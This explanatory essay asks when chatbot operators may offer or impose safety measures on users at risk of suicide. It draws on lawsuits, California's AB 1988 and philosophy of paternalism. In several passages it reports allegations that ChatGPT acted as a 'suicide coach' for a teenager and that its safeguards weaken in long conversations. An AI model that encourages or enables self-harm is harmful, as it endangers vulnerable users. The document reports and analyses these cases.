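# Offering or Imposing Safety Interventions on Vulnerable Chatbot Users

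## What a chatbot operator can do when a user seems at risk

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the main or only source of mental health support for millions of people, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Some users are vulnerable, meaning that age, crisis, illness, dependence or isolation makes them more likely than most to come to harm through a conversation. A chatbot's operator, the company that makes it available, can respond in two broad ways. An offered intervention is a safety measure the user can easily decline or dismiss, such as a link to a crisis line. An imposed intervention is one the user cannot decline at the time, such as a lockout or a message sent to a relative without consent. Clinicians, companies, legislators and bereaved families disagree about when an operator may impose an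 intervention rather than offer one.

Suppose a woman, Ruth, opens a general-purpose chatbot at eleven at night and is still typing at two. She has talked about work, an argument with her sister and how badly she sleeps, and now she writes that life is not worth living. She may be in danger tonight, or she may be worn out and speaking loosely. The operator has her words, the length of the session and perhaps an estimate of her age. It usually has no record of earlier suicide attempts or self-harm, which Saltz and Leibowicz call the most reliable indicators of future risk.

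### Ten responses, from mild to forceful

| Response | What Ruth can still do | Who learns of the conversation | How easily anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Anything, including changing the subject | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Hotline link | Ignore it and go on typing | Nobody, unless she calls | Nothing to undo |
| Break reminder | Dismiss it | Nobody | At once |
| Limit she can lift | Lift it and carry on | Nobody | At once, in her settings |
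| Limit only a parent can lift | Ask the parent, or use another product | Nobody; the parent knows only the schedule | When the parent agrees |
| Forced pause | Call someone, or use another product | Nobody, or a reviewer if only a reviewer can end it | When the timer or the reviewer ends it |
| Human review | Keep talking | An employee or contractor of the operator | Nobody can unread a conversation |
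| Alert to a relative | Keep talking, and explain herself | The relative, at least in outline | She can correct the alert but not recall it |
| Emergency dispatch | Little, once responders arrive | Dispatcher, police or ambulance crew | Not at all |
| Loss of the account | Use another service | Usually a reviewer | On appeal, if the operator allows one |

The order is approximate. Human review takes no decisions away from Ruth, but a stranger reads what she wrote, and she may mind that more than a ten-minute pause. Losing the account comes last because it can be permanent, though a police officer at her door is clearly more intrusive that night.

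The mildest interventions depend almost entirely on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and direct the user to help, such as the 988 suicide and crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI also acknowledged a weakness that bears directly on Ruth. The safeguards work best in short exchanges, and parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so a model that gave the right number in the first hour may give a harmful answer in the third. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases after it gave GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, short summaries of earlier warning signs. That figure measures only the model's replies, and users still decide what to do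 next.

Some users do not take up a referral to a crisis line. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who hid the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her therapist while describing it to ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it before she died by suicide in February 2025. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess that risk. Rottenberg's case does not show whether a stronger measure would have saved her, or whether the prospect of one would have kept her from confiding in anyone, including ChatGPT.

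Reminders and time limits address the length of a session, whatever its content. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use, and Ruth can dismiss the suggestion. An operator could also offer a midnight cut-off that she can switch off in her settings. Switching it off would take a few seconds and might make her notice the hour. If Ruth were fifteen, a parent could set the "quiet hours" described in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and she could not use the chatbot during those hours or change the setting. Either of them could unlink the two accounts at any time, which would end the parent's control over the settings, but OpenAI would notify the parent if Ruth did it.

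A forced pause goes further because Ruth cannot end it by changing a setting. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill under which a chatbot would warn a user after one credible sign of intended harm. After a second sign within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Ruth's remark might bring only the warning, or nothing, since people who say that life is not worth living do not always want to hurt themselves. The stated purpose of the pause is to interrupt rumination and turn the user towards human support. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation may abandon someone in a moment of crisis.

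OpenAI has changed its instructions to its models about conversations involving self-harm. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that, according to court papers, guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse these conversations outright. By May 2024, the guidance was that the model "should not change or quit the conversation", though it still must not encourage or enable self-harm.

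The next responses involve escalation, which means passing a case from the chatbot to a person, such as a reviewer, counsellor, relative or emergency worker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out one route for adults. Ruth would first have to nominate someone, who would have to accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detected a serious concern, ChatGPT would notify Ruth that it might contact her nominee and suggest ways to start the conversation herself. A small trained team would then aim to review the exchange in under an hour. If the team shared the concern, it would send the nominee a brief message giving the general reason, without a transcript. According to the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no conversation goes to a reviewer under this feature unless the user has received the notice. Because Ruth can remove her contact at any time,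 the alert imposes much less on her than one that an operator sends to her sister unasked. The feature does not help users who never nominated anyone.

Safety interventions for teenagers depend less on the user's consent. Safety notifications turn on when a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and only the parent can opt out. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and judged that better than staying silent.

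OpenAI has been most hesitant about emergency dispatch. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was working out when to contact emergency services about teenagers whose parents it could not reach. There are reasons to hesitate besides privacy. People with experience of suicidal crisis told Saltz and Leibowicz that "active rescue" can be fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. They also said that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital.

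An operator can also close a user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes bans for people who use ChatGPT to plan violence. The company may disable the account, close the person's other accounts and try to block new ones, and the person can appeal. AB 1988 would also allow an operator's crisis policy to include cancelling an account. If Ruth's account were cancelled, she could lose the only place where she had admitted how she felt.

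### Binding the company and binding the user

Talk of "mandatory safeguards" tends to conflate whether the law binds the company with whether the company binds the user. California's existing law on companion chatbots does the first without requiring the second. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions, though legal definitions vary and can include general-purpose products. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises the law, operators must have a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. Users can ignore both the referral and the reminder. If the operator knew that Ruth was fifteen, it would have to remind her to take a break at about two in the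 morning, but she could keep typing all night.

An operator can also impose an intervention that no statute requires, such as banning a user under its own terms of use. AB 1988 would require operators to impose a pause that users could not refuse. Trusted Contact is voluntary for both parties, since OpenAI chose to build it and adults choose whether to enrol.

Which objections to a rule are fair depends on whether it binds the company or the user. A company required to show a hotline link can object to the cost or raise free speech concerns, as technology industry groups did in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025). It can't fairly object that users lose the freedom to keep talking, because they don't, but that is a strong objection to a forced pause.

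### Paternalism, nudges and threats to other people

That last complaint is about what philosophers call paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. Locking Ruth out for her own safety is paternalistic, but showing her a phone number is not, because it does not interfere with any choice. Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only when a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary.

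A break reminder is a nudge, a change in how a product presents options that steers people without forbidding any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Many nudges work through a default, the setting that applies unless someone changes it. In ChatGPT's parental controls, quiet hours are off by default and safety notifications are on, so a parent who links the accounts and changes nothing else gets alerts but no quiet hours. How much a default restricts someone depends on who can change it. Ruth can undo a midnight cut-off in her own settings, but not one that only her mother can change.

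Intervening is not paternalistic when the danger is to someone else. If Ruth had written that she meant to hurt her sister, an operator that ended the conversation or called the police would be acting to protect the sister. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Courts can also intervene to prevent such harm. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his ex-girlfriend sued. He had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her.

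Protecting other people is a clearer justification for intervening than protecting users from themselves, but the facts can be just as unclear. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not gone to the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time. The same measure can also serve both purposes. AB 1988 would apply the same pause to users who threaten to harm themselves and to users who threaten others, though it would be paternalistic only towards the first group.

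### Kinds of vulnerability

The case for letting someone else control a user's settings is clearest for children, because parents already make many decisions for them and childhood lasts for years. But it is hard to tell which users are children. OpenAI planned to apply teenage settings whenever its age estimate was uncertain, so some adults would also get them and have to prove their age to remove them.

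An acute suicidal crisis can pass much faster. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. That is a reason to act quickly and to prefer measures that expire, because a permanent ban imposed over a brief crisis would long outlast the danger.

A person with psychosis or mania may feel no distress. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and announces a plan to drive around the clock. A crisis line would probably seem irrelevant to someone in that state, and a chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the belief. OpenAI planned to have the chatbot explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest instead.

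Dependence builds up over many sessions and may not be evident from any single message. OpenAI lists emotional reliance separately from mental health emergencies, which is sensible because a hotline number is of little help to someone who cannot stop talking to the chatbot. A daily time limit at least restricts how long they can spend on it.

Three hours of conversation with a chatbot may be a reasonable response to loneliness, which is not an illness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in an analysis largely about harm, lists comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement among the benefits of companion chatbots. Locking a lonely user out would remove these benefits without replacing them.

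These conditions overlap, and Ruth might have any of them. The sentence she typed could also have come from a schoolgirl, a woman in danger tonight, someone on a third night without sleep, a user who has done this every night since spring, or a widow with nobody to call. Locking all of them out would fail several of them, and so would giving them all a phone number.

### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

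NPR estimated from OpenAI's figures that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that scale, operators were bound to face a choice between offering safety interventions and imposing them, and lawsuits made it urgent. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health harms (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with the claims that states had recently settled with Meta.

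The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". The Los Angeles Times reported that they sought, among other remedies, a requirement that conversations end automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025).

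If OpenAI's count is right, the chatbot offered Raine help many times, and part of the dispute is whether a company must at some point do more than repeat such offers. The other part is the allegation that the chatbot itself did harm, which repeated referrals would not rebut.

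## The case for offering help and leaving the choice to the user

Suppose Ruth reads the hotline number, ignores it and keeps typing. People who would let her do so can draw on a long philosophical tradition, on behavioural economics, and on a practical worry about what users will say if speaking openly has consequences.

### Mill on knowing one's own interests

Accounts of this tradition usually start with the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," and held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others.

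Mill argues in part that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. An outsider has to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for this person, so interference in someone's private conduct will probably be misguided. A chatbot operator is such an outsider. Ruth knows whether she says such things every winter, whether her sister is awake in the next room, and whether the chatbot is stopping her from sleeping or giving her company.

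Mill also thought that choosing is valuable in itself. In his third chapter, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, he adopts the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that people should develop their powers as fully as possible and need freedom to do so. Judgement grows with use, like a muscle. If Ruth decides at two in the morning to close the laptop, she practises her judgement, which she wouldn't do if a timer ended the session for her.

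The argument from knowledge fails when an outsider knows better, and an operator that has watched millions of conversations might sometimes recognise a pattern that Ruth can't see. The argument from development still holds in those cases, but it depends on Ruth being alive to use the judgement she develops.

Mill allowed others to reason or plead with a person who is harming only himself, but not to compel him. That permits a supportive reply, a hotline link or a break reminder. He made some exceptions to the ban on compulsion, such as holding back a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. His principle also excludes anyone who still needs to be looked after by others, so it would not protect Ruth's choices if she were a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes this as a difference in the burden of proof, which falls on the person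 who objects to interfering with a child, but on the person who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind.

### Putting one person's judgement in place of another's

Better prediction would weaken Mill's argument from knowledge. It would do nothing to the argument of Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, whose *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) locates the trouble in the motive. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, sets out Shiffrin's account. One person behaves paternalistically towards another when four things are true:

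- The behaviour aims to affect the other person, or matters within that person's legitimate control.
- It substitutes the first person's judgement or agency for the other's.
- It concerns the other person's own interests, or something else that is properly theirs to decide.
- The first person does it on the grounds that his or her own judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, superior.

A paternalist can meet all four conditions without being mistaken. An operator that locks Ruth out because it thinks she has talked long enough meets them even if she has. Shiffrin holds that such behaviour conveys a special insult to people capable of running their own lives. A break reminder less clearly meets the conditions, because Ruth learns from it that three hours have passed and still decides for herself what to do.

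If Groll (2018) is right, owning a chatbot does not settle whether a company may withhold it from Ruth for her own benefit, even if, as the company might argue, nobody has a right to use its servers. *Paternalism and Rights* gives the example of Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts and can get to the next one only in her friend Rob's car. Rob hides his keys to protect her hearing. He violates none of her property rights, because the keys are his, but Groll argues that he still wrongs her. Competent adults, on this view, have a right that nobody else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation, which can be implicit, as it is with most presents. An adult who nominates a trusted contact has given that authorisation explicitly.

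The right Groll defends belongs only to competent people, and Shiffrin does not consider it paternalism to treat children as children. So neither argument gives much protection to a fifteen-year-old, or to an adult who has lost the capacity to decide.

Fox doubts that paternalism is a distinct kind of insult. He thinks the offence is an ordinary lack of respect, and that genuine concern for the other person lessens it and partly excuses interference that turns out to be wrong. A mother who takes away a phone at midnight has that excuse, but a company that ends a conversation because it fears a lawsuit does not. Ruth might well resent the company's pause more, even though a company protecting itself is not, strictly speaking, being paternalistic.

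### Steering people while leaving the exit open

All this limits what an operator may do to Ruth but gives little guidance on how to help her. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) offer a more practical programme. They describe a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what people take. She has to put something first, and she can arrange the dishes to make her customers better off, at random, or to make people as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Putting the fruit before the desserts also doesn't force anyone to eat fruit. Their approach, which they call libertarian paternalism, is to steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose something else. They use "paternalism" more broadly than usual, since their version doesn't require interfering with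 anyone's choice.

Thaler and Sunstein's best evidence comes from American retirement plans. Employees usually had to fill in a form to join, but some employers switched to enrolling everyone who did not opt out. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% after the switch, although employees were equally free to join or stay out under both rules. They attribute the difference partly to inertia and partly to the impression that someone had chosen the default for good reasons.

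A chatbot has no neutral design either. Someone has to decide whether its replies end with a question that invites another message, and whether anything happens after three hours of use. Letting the session continue without comment is also a design choice. People who object that a break reminder meddles with Ruth's choice overlook that leaving the reminder out would influence her too.

It is harder to say which arrangement is best for her. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, proposes that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. An operator can't simply infer that judgement from users' behaviour, which depends partly on the default. Thaler and Sunstein suggest some substitutes that an operator could apply to reminders. It could work out what most users would pick if they had to choose, make every new user choose whether to have reminders and how often,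 or switch reminders on for everyone and count how many people turn them off. The last test is the least convincing, because the inertia that makes defaults powerful would also stop people from turning off reminders they disliked.

Declining an intervention has to be easy as well as allowed. In a longer companion paper, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and Thaler treat the difference between steering and blocking as a matter of degree. A seat-belt law with a large fine blocks a choice for most purposes, but it comes closer to a suggestion as the expected fine falls towards zero. Their general rule is that people should be able to avoid the planner's preferred option easily. A break reminder that Ruth can dismiss with a tap plainly meets this rule. One that makes her type out a reason is more doubtful, and one that makes her wait ten minutes locks her out for that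 time.

Sunstein and Thaler accepted some obstacles to opting out. They thought an employer might make workers wait, or talk to an adviser, before leaving a savings plan. But a worker who leaves the plan a few weeks late loses very little, whereas ten minutes without a reply from a chatbot could matter a great deal to a person in distress.

### Who pays for a reminder

How much inconvenience is acceptable depends on who bears it. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a standard that they called asymmetric paternalism. A good measure brings large benefits to people who are making a mistake and costs little or nothing to people who aren't. In their notation, a measure is worth having if

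pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

where p is the share of people who are making the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost of putting the measure in place and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits. Asymmetric paternalism favours measures for which C is close to zero. That is attractive when nobody knows p, because a measure that costs bystanders almost nothing can be worthwhile even if it helps only a few people.

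In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults still typing to a chatbot after three hours, 50 have lost track of the time and would gain an hour's sleep by stopping, while the other 950 have good reasons to continue. A reminder that takes five seconds to dismiss would use about 79 minutes of those 950 people's time in total. The other 50 would gain 3,000 minutes of sleep if they all heeded it, and 300 if only five did. A compulsory ten-minute break would use 9,500 minutes of the 950 people's time, more than three times the sleep gained even if all 50 others went to bed.

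The calculation leaves out implementation costs and profits. It also measures everything in minutes, which is reasonable for lost sleep but would be absurd for a suicidal crisis, where preventing one death would outweigh any number of ten-minute delays. The standard therefore supports dismissible reminders much more firmly for ordinary overuse than for emergencies.

### What users may stop saying

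There is also a practical argument for leaving the choice to the user, and this one applies even in emergencies. If Ruth expects that an honest answer will end the conversation or bring in a reviewer or the police, she has a reason not to give one. She would learn what not to type from the warning that California's AB 1988 would require before a pause. She might then describe her state more vaguely or take it to another product, and the operator would lose the information it needs to help her.

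The loss might be greatest for the people in most danger, since someone who has decided to die, or who fears being sent to a psychiatric ward, has the strongest motive to hide that danger. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that fear of the ward already keeps some people away from helplines. Some crisis lines refuse to send rescuers without the caller's consent for much the same reason.

Research on doctors offers some support for this approach. *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. Each pupil listened to a recording of a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing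 to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the promise with exceptions.

Those differences are real but moderate, and they concern what teenagers said they would do after hearing a recording. Adults typing to a chatbot at night may not react the same way, since they may never read the policy or may forget that anyone could see their words. The size of the effect among chatbot users is unknown. A direct test would tell a random group of users that certain statements trigger a pause or an alert, then compare what they disclose with what other users disclose.

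Disclosure also has to lead to help. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months and still died. If a chatbot responds badly or can only repeat a phone number, keeping the user talking is worth much less than this argument implies.

### Opponents of compulsory limits

In the current debate over chatbot laws, one version of this case rests more on differences between families than on philosophy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) advises legislators against regulating time limits, banning chatbots for all minors or requiring age checks for every user. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for some regulation, and wants rules that address children's conversations about suicide. Ambrose also wants companies to give parents time limits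 and content filters that are easy to find, arguing that families differ and a single rule can't fit them all.

So Ambrose objects mainly to the state setting the limit. A time limit that a mother sets is still imposed from her daughter's point of view. The foundation is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, and such companies would have to build and enforce any compulsory limits. These ties are a reason to ask for evidence that parents find and use the controls, though they don't refute the point about families.

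Other opponents distrust the people who would write the rules. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argued that evidence of human error is a poor reason to hand decisions to officials, who also make errors and have less at stake in getting another person's life right. Sunstein's essay describes a related group of scholars who prefer to improve people's general ability to decide, through what they call "boosts". For a chatbot user, that might mean teaching her to notice when a conversation is repeating itself, which would help her with any product.

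Sunstein accepts some limits on freedom of choice. He supports compulsory seat belts, and says that advocates of nudging might accept a mandate where the evidence for it is very strong, even if it protects people only from their own mistakes. On that view, anyone who wants compulsory chatbot pauses has to show that they work.

### Do nudges bypass the user's reasoning?

Some people who share Mill's concern for autonomy object to nudges. Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, grant that nudges leave people's options almost untouched. Their objection, quoted by Collins (2018) in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, is that many nudges work by means other than rational persuasion, so people have less control over their own deliberation and their actions reflect "the tactics of the choice architect". They suggest that a government that flashed hidden messages during television programmes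 to make viewers brush their teeth could threaten liberty more than one that punished drivers for not wearing seat belts, because the drivers at least know about the penalty and make up their own minds. Gingerich (2015) notes that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also found "an element of insult" in Sunstein's enthusiasm for nudges, which is close to Shiffrin's complaint about paternalism.

This means an offer is not always gentler than a rule. An operator that wanted Ruth to go to bed could make the chatbot's replies shorter and duller after midnight without telling her. She could still carry on as long as she liked, so the design would pass the test of an easy exit. But she could not object, because she would not know that anyone was trying to influence her. An announced ten-minute pause would deceive her less, although it would restrict her more.

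The best reply is that nudges differ, as Hausman and Welch themselves say. They accept influence that nobody can avoid, and they see little threat in cooling-off periods, which counteract haste without pushing people towards a particular answer. They also consider whether a person's judgement would have been just as distorted if nobody had designed anything. A message that tells Ruth she has been typing for three hours and asks whether she wants to continue does well by these standards, because it is true and visible and gives her something to reason about.

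The objection still partly applies to reminders. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that paternalistic nudges correct flawed deliberation through the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws. A reminder with a large "Stop for tonight" button and a tiny grey "Continue" relies on inattention. The objection therefore counts against hidden or lopsided designs. An operator can meet most of it by using only nudges it would be willing to explain to the user.

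### How much do nudges achieve?

The other objection is that offers may respect the user but accomplish very little. Sunstein reports that supporters of coercive paternalism ask why anyone would make marginal changes instead of solving the problem. Estimates of how well nudges work have fallen sharply as researchers have examined publication bias more closely.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies covering over two million people. In their corrected analysis, the average gap between nudged and control groups was 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). If results follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would do better than about two-thirds of people who were not nudged. Changing the structure of a choice, such as by setting a default, worked better than providing information or helping people follow through on their intentions.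 A break reminder belongs with these weaker kinds of nudge. Mertens and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

*No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data using several statistical models that estimate how many disappointing results went unpublished, giving more weight to the models that fitted best. The average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person would do better than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect. But results varied widely between studies, so some nudges may still work well.

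For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 randomised trials, including unpublished ones, and 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase over the control groups. In a comparison set of trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points, or about 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

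The government trials are probably the better guide to what a large chatbot company should expect, since they tested nudges at scale and their results include the nudges that failed. But they mostly concerned everyday decisions, and a letter about a public programme is very different from a hotline link that someone reads in despair. The link could be more effective than those nudges because the need is urgent, or less effective because hopelessness makes every suggestion look pointless.

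Supporters of offered help can fairly reply that a small effect is worth having when the offer is so easy to make. By OpenAI's figures, more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a better-designed referral persuaded an extra 1.4% of them to contact a crisis line, about 14,000 more people would do so each week. But it would not change the behaviour of more than 980,000 others, and the ease of making the offer is a weak reason to do nothing more for any of them who are in immediate danger.

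## The case for imposing limits when judgement is impaired or life is at risk

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that an official, or anyone else, may hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. He says this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river.

This permission is narrow, because if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks people should warn the man and let him decide. He makes an exception for a child, for someone delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from reflecting fully.

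Ruth does not fit Mill's main example well, because the man on the bridge is mistaken about the bridge, whereas a person who means to die may know exactly what she is doing. The exception may fit her better. She has typed for three hours without sleeping and keeps returning to the argument with her sister, which could count as absorption. But Mill does not say how absorbed someone has to be, and a loose reading would cover anybody who is upset.

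### How voluntary a choice has to be

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to set that threshold in *Harm to Self* (1986), part of his treatise on the limits of the criminal law. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is coerced, mistaken about the facts, reasoning badly, giving it little thought, or in an emotional state that hinders clear thinking. Few choices are fully voluntary by this standard, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was voluntary enough given what was at stake.

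Feinberg's standard for treating a choice as voluntary rises with the gravity and probability of the harm. Nobody needs to stop a man who mistakes cherry jam for strawberry and puts it on his toast, but somebody needs to stop him if he mistakes poison for salt and is about to season his eggs with it. The standard also rises if the harm is irreversible, because nobody could later correct a mistake about whether the person had really chosen it. A decision to die therefore has to meet a very strict standard, while a decision to lose a night's sleep has to meet hardly any.

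Feinberg thought suicidal people's reasons were too varied for anyone to infer much from the intention alone, so he did not assume that they were incapable of choosing. In his view, the size and finality of the harm justify stopping them, but only for long enough to find out whether the choice is truly theirs. If it is, others have to let them proceed.

On this view, a forced pause needs a purpose beyond delay. If the operator locks Ruth out for ten minutes and nobody asks how she is, the operator has interrupted her without learning anything. A reviewer who reads the transcript learns a little, and a counsellor who talks to her could learn much more.

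The operator also has to be clear that it is overriding Ruth's choice to keep typing, not a choice to die. Typing is dangerous only if the conversation is making her worse or keeping her from help, so an operator that relies on Feinberg needs evidence about the conversation as well as her state of mind.

Feinberg also distinguished mistakes of fact from unusual values. The sleepless user in OpenAI's example, who thinks he can drive around the clock, is wrong about the effects of sleeplessness, so a soft paternalist may stop him. A user who knows she will be exhausted tomorrow but thinks the conversation is worth it has made a judgement about her own life, and Feinberg would not let others overrule it even if they thought it foolish.

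Arneson thinks Feinberg holds this line too rigidly, because interferences differ enormously in how much self-determination they take away. A seat-belt law takes away very little, while a religious government that dictates nearly every important choice takes away almost all of it. He argues that it is fanatical to insist on the right to self-determination when the loss is slight and the person stands to gain a great deal. He would find a ten-minute pause that saved a life easy to justify, even if the person was thinking clearly when they chose to die. The argument gives weaker support to sending the police, which is much more intrusive, and to any pause that is unlikely to help.

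### Compulsion for competent adults

Unlike Feinberg, the philosopher Sarah Conly does not require a defect in the particular person's choice. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, that education often fails to correct them, and that the state may therefore compel competent adults for their own good. She imagines a man about to drink poison that he takes for a sports drink. Someone tells him what it is and he refuses to believe it, so she would pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary situations are similar, because people can know the facts about smoking or debt without taking them in. She would ban cigarettes and limit both restaurant portions and personal borrowing.

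Conly considers nudges "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges had small effects in government trials, which supports her case. She also rejects Feinberg's dividing line because she sees no clear point at which a person becomes informed or a choice becomes voluntary. She concludes that the only way to decide whether to interfere is to compare the benefits and drawbacks.

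Conly sets four conditions for compulsory measures. A measure must serve a long-term goal that the people affected already have, and it must work. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including how people feel about being compelled, and no more efficient measure should be available. A compulsory midnight cut-off for chatbots might meet the first condition, because most people still typing at 2 a.m. would probably like to sleep more. It would fail the second if they opened another app instead, and the fourth if a reminder worked nearly as well with fewer drawbacks. Conly's theory is more permissive than Feinberg's, but applying it honestly requires much more evidence.

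The case for compulsion also depends on who imposes it. Conly trusts government partly because officials are not tempted by the reward in front of the person choosing. A chatbot company has a stake in the user's choice, since it may profit from a longer session or fear a lawsuit after a bad one. Mill made a similar point about people who sell alcohol, whose interest in promoting drunkenness he called "a real evil" that justified the state in restricting them. Both arguments support laws that regulate companies better than they support letting companies decide when to restrict their users.

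Conly's approach is hard to reconcile with a competent adult's widely accepted right to refuse a blood transfusion or chemotherapy, even when the refusal will probably be fatal and the doctors think it a terrible mistake. When a patient refuses, hospitals ask whether the patient is able to make the decision, not whether treatment by force would do more good than harm.

### What clinicians mean by capacity

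Psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso described an influential version of that test in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988). It looks for four abilities, which for Ruth might concern a decision to decline a crisis line tonight:

- **Understanding:** she can grasp what the crisis line is and what it offers.
- **Appreciation:** she recognises that the information applies to her, including the possibility that she is in danger.
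- **Reasoning:** she can compare calling with not calling and follow the consequences of each.
- **Expressing a choice:** she can say what she has decided and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

The test of mental capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person may fail it at night and pass it the next morning. Adults are presumed to have capacity unless shown otherwise. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

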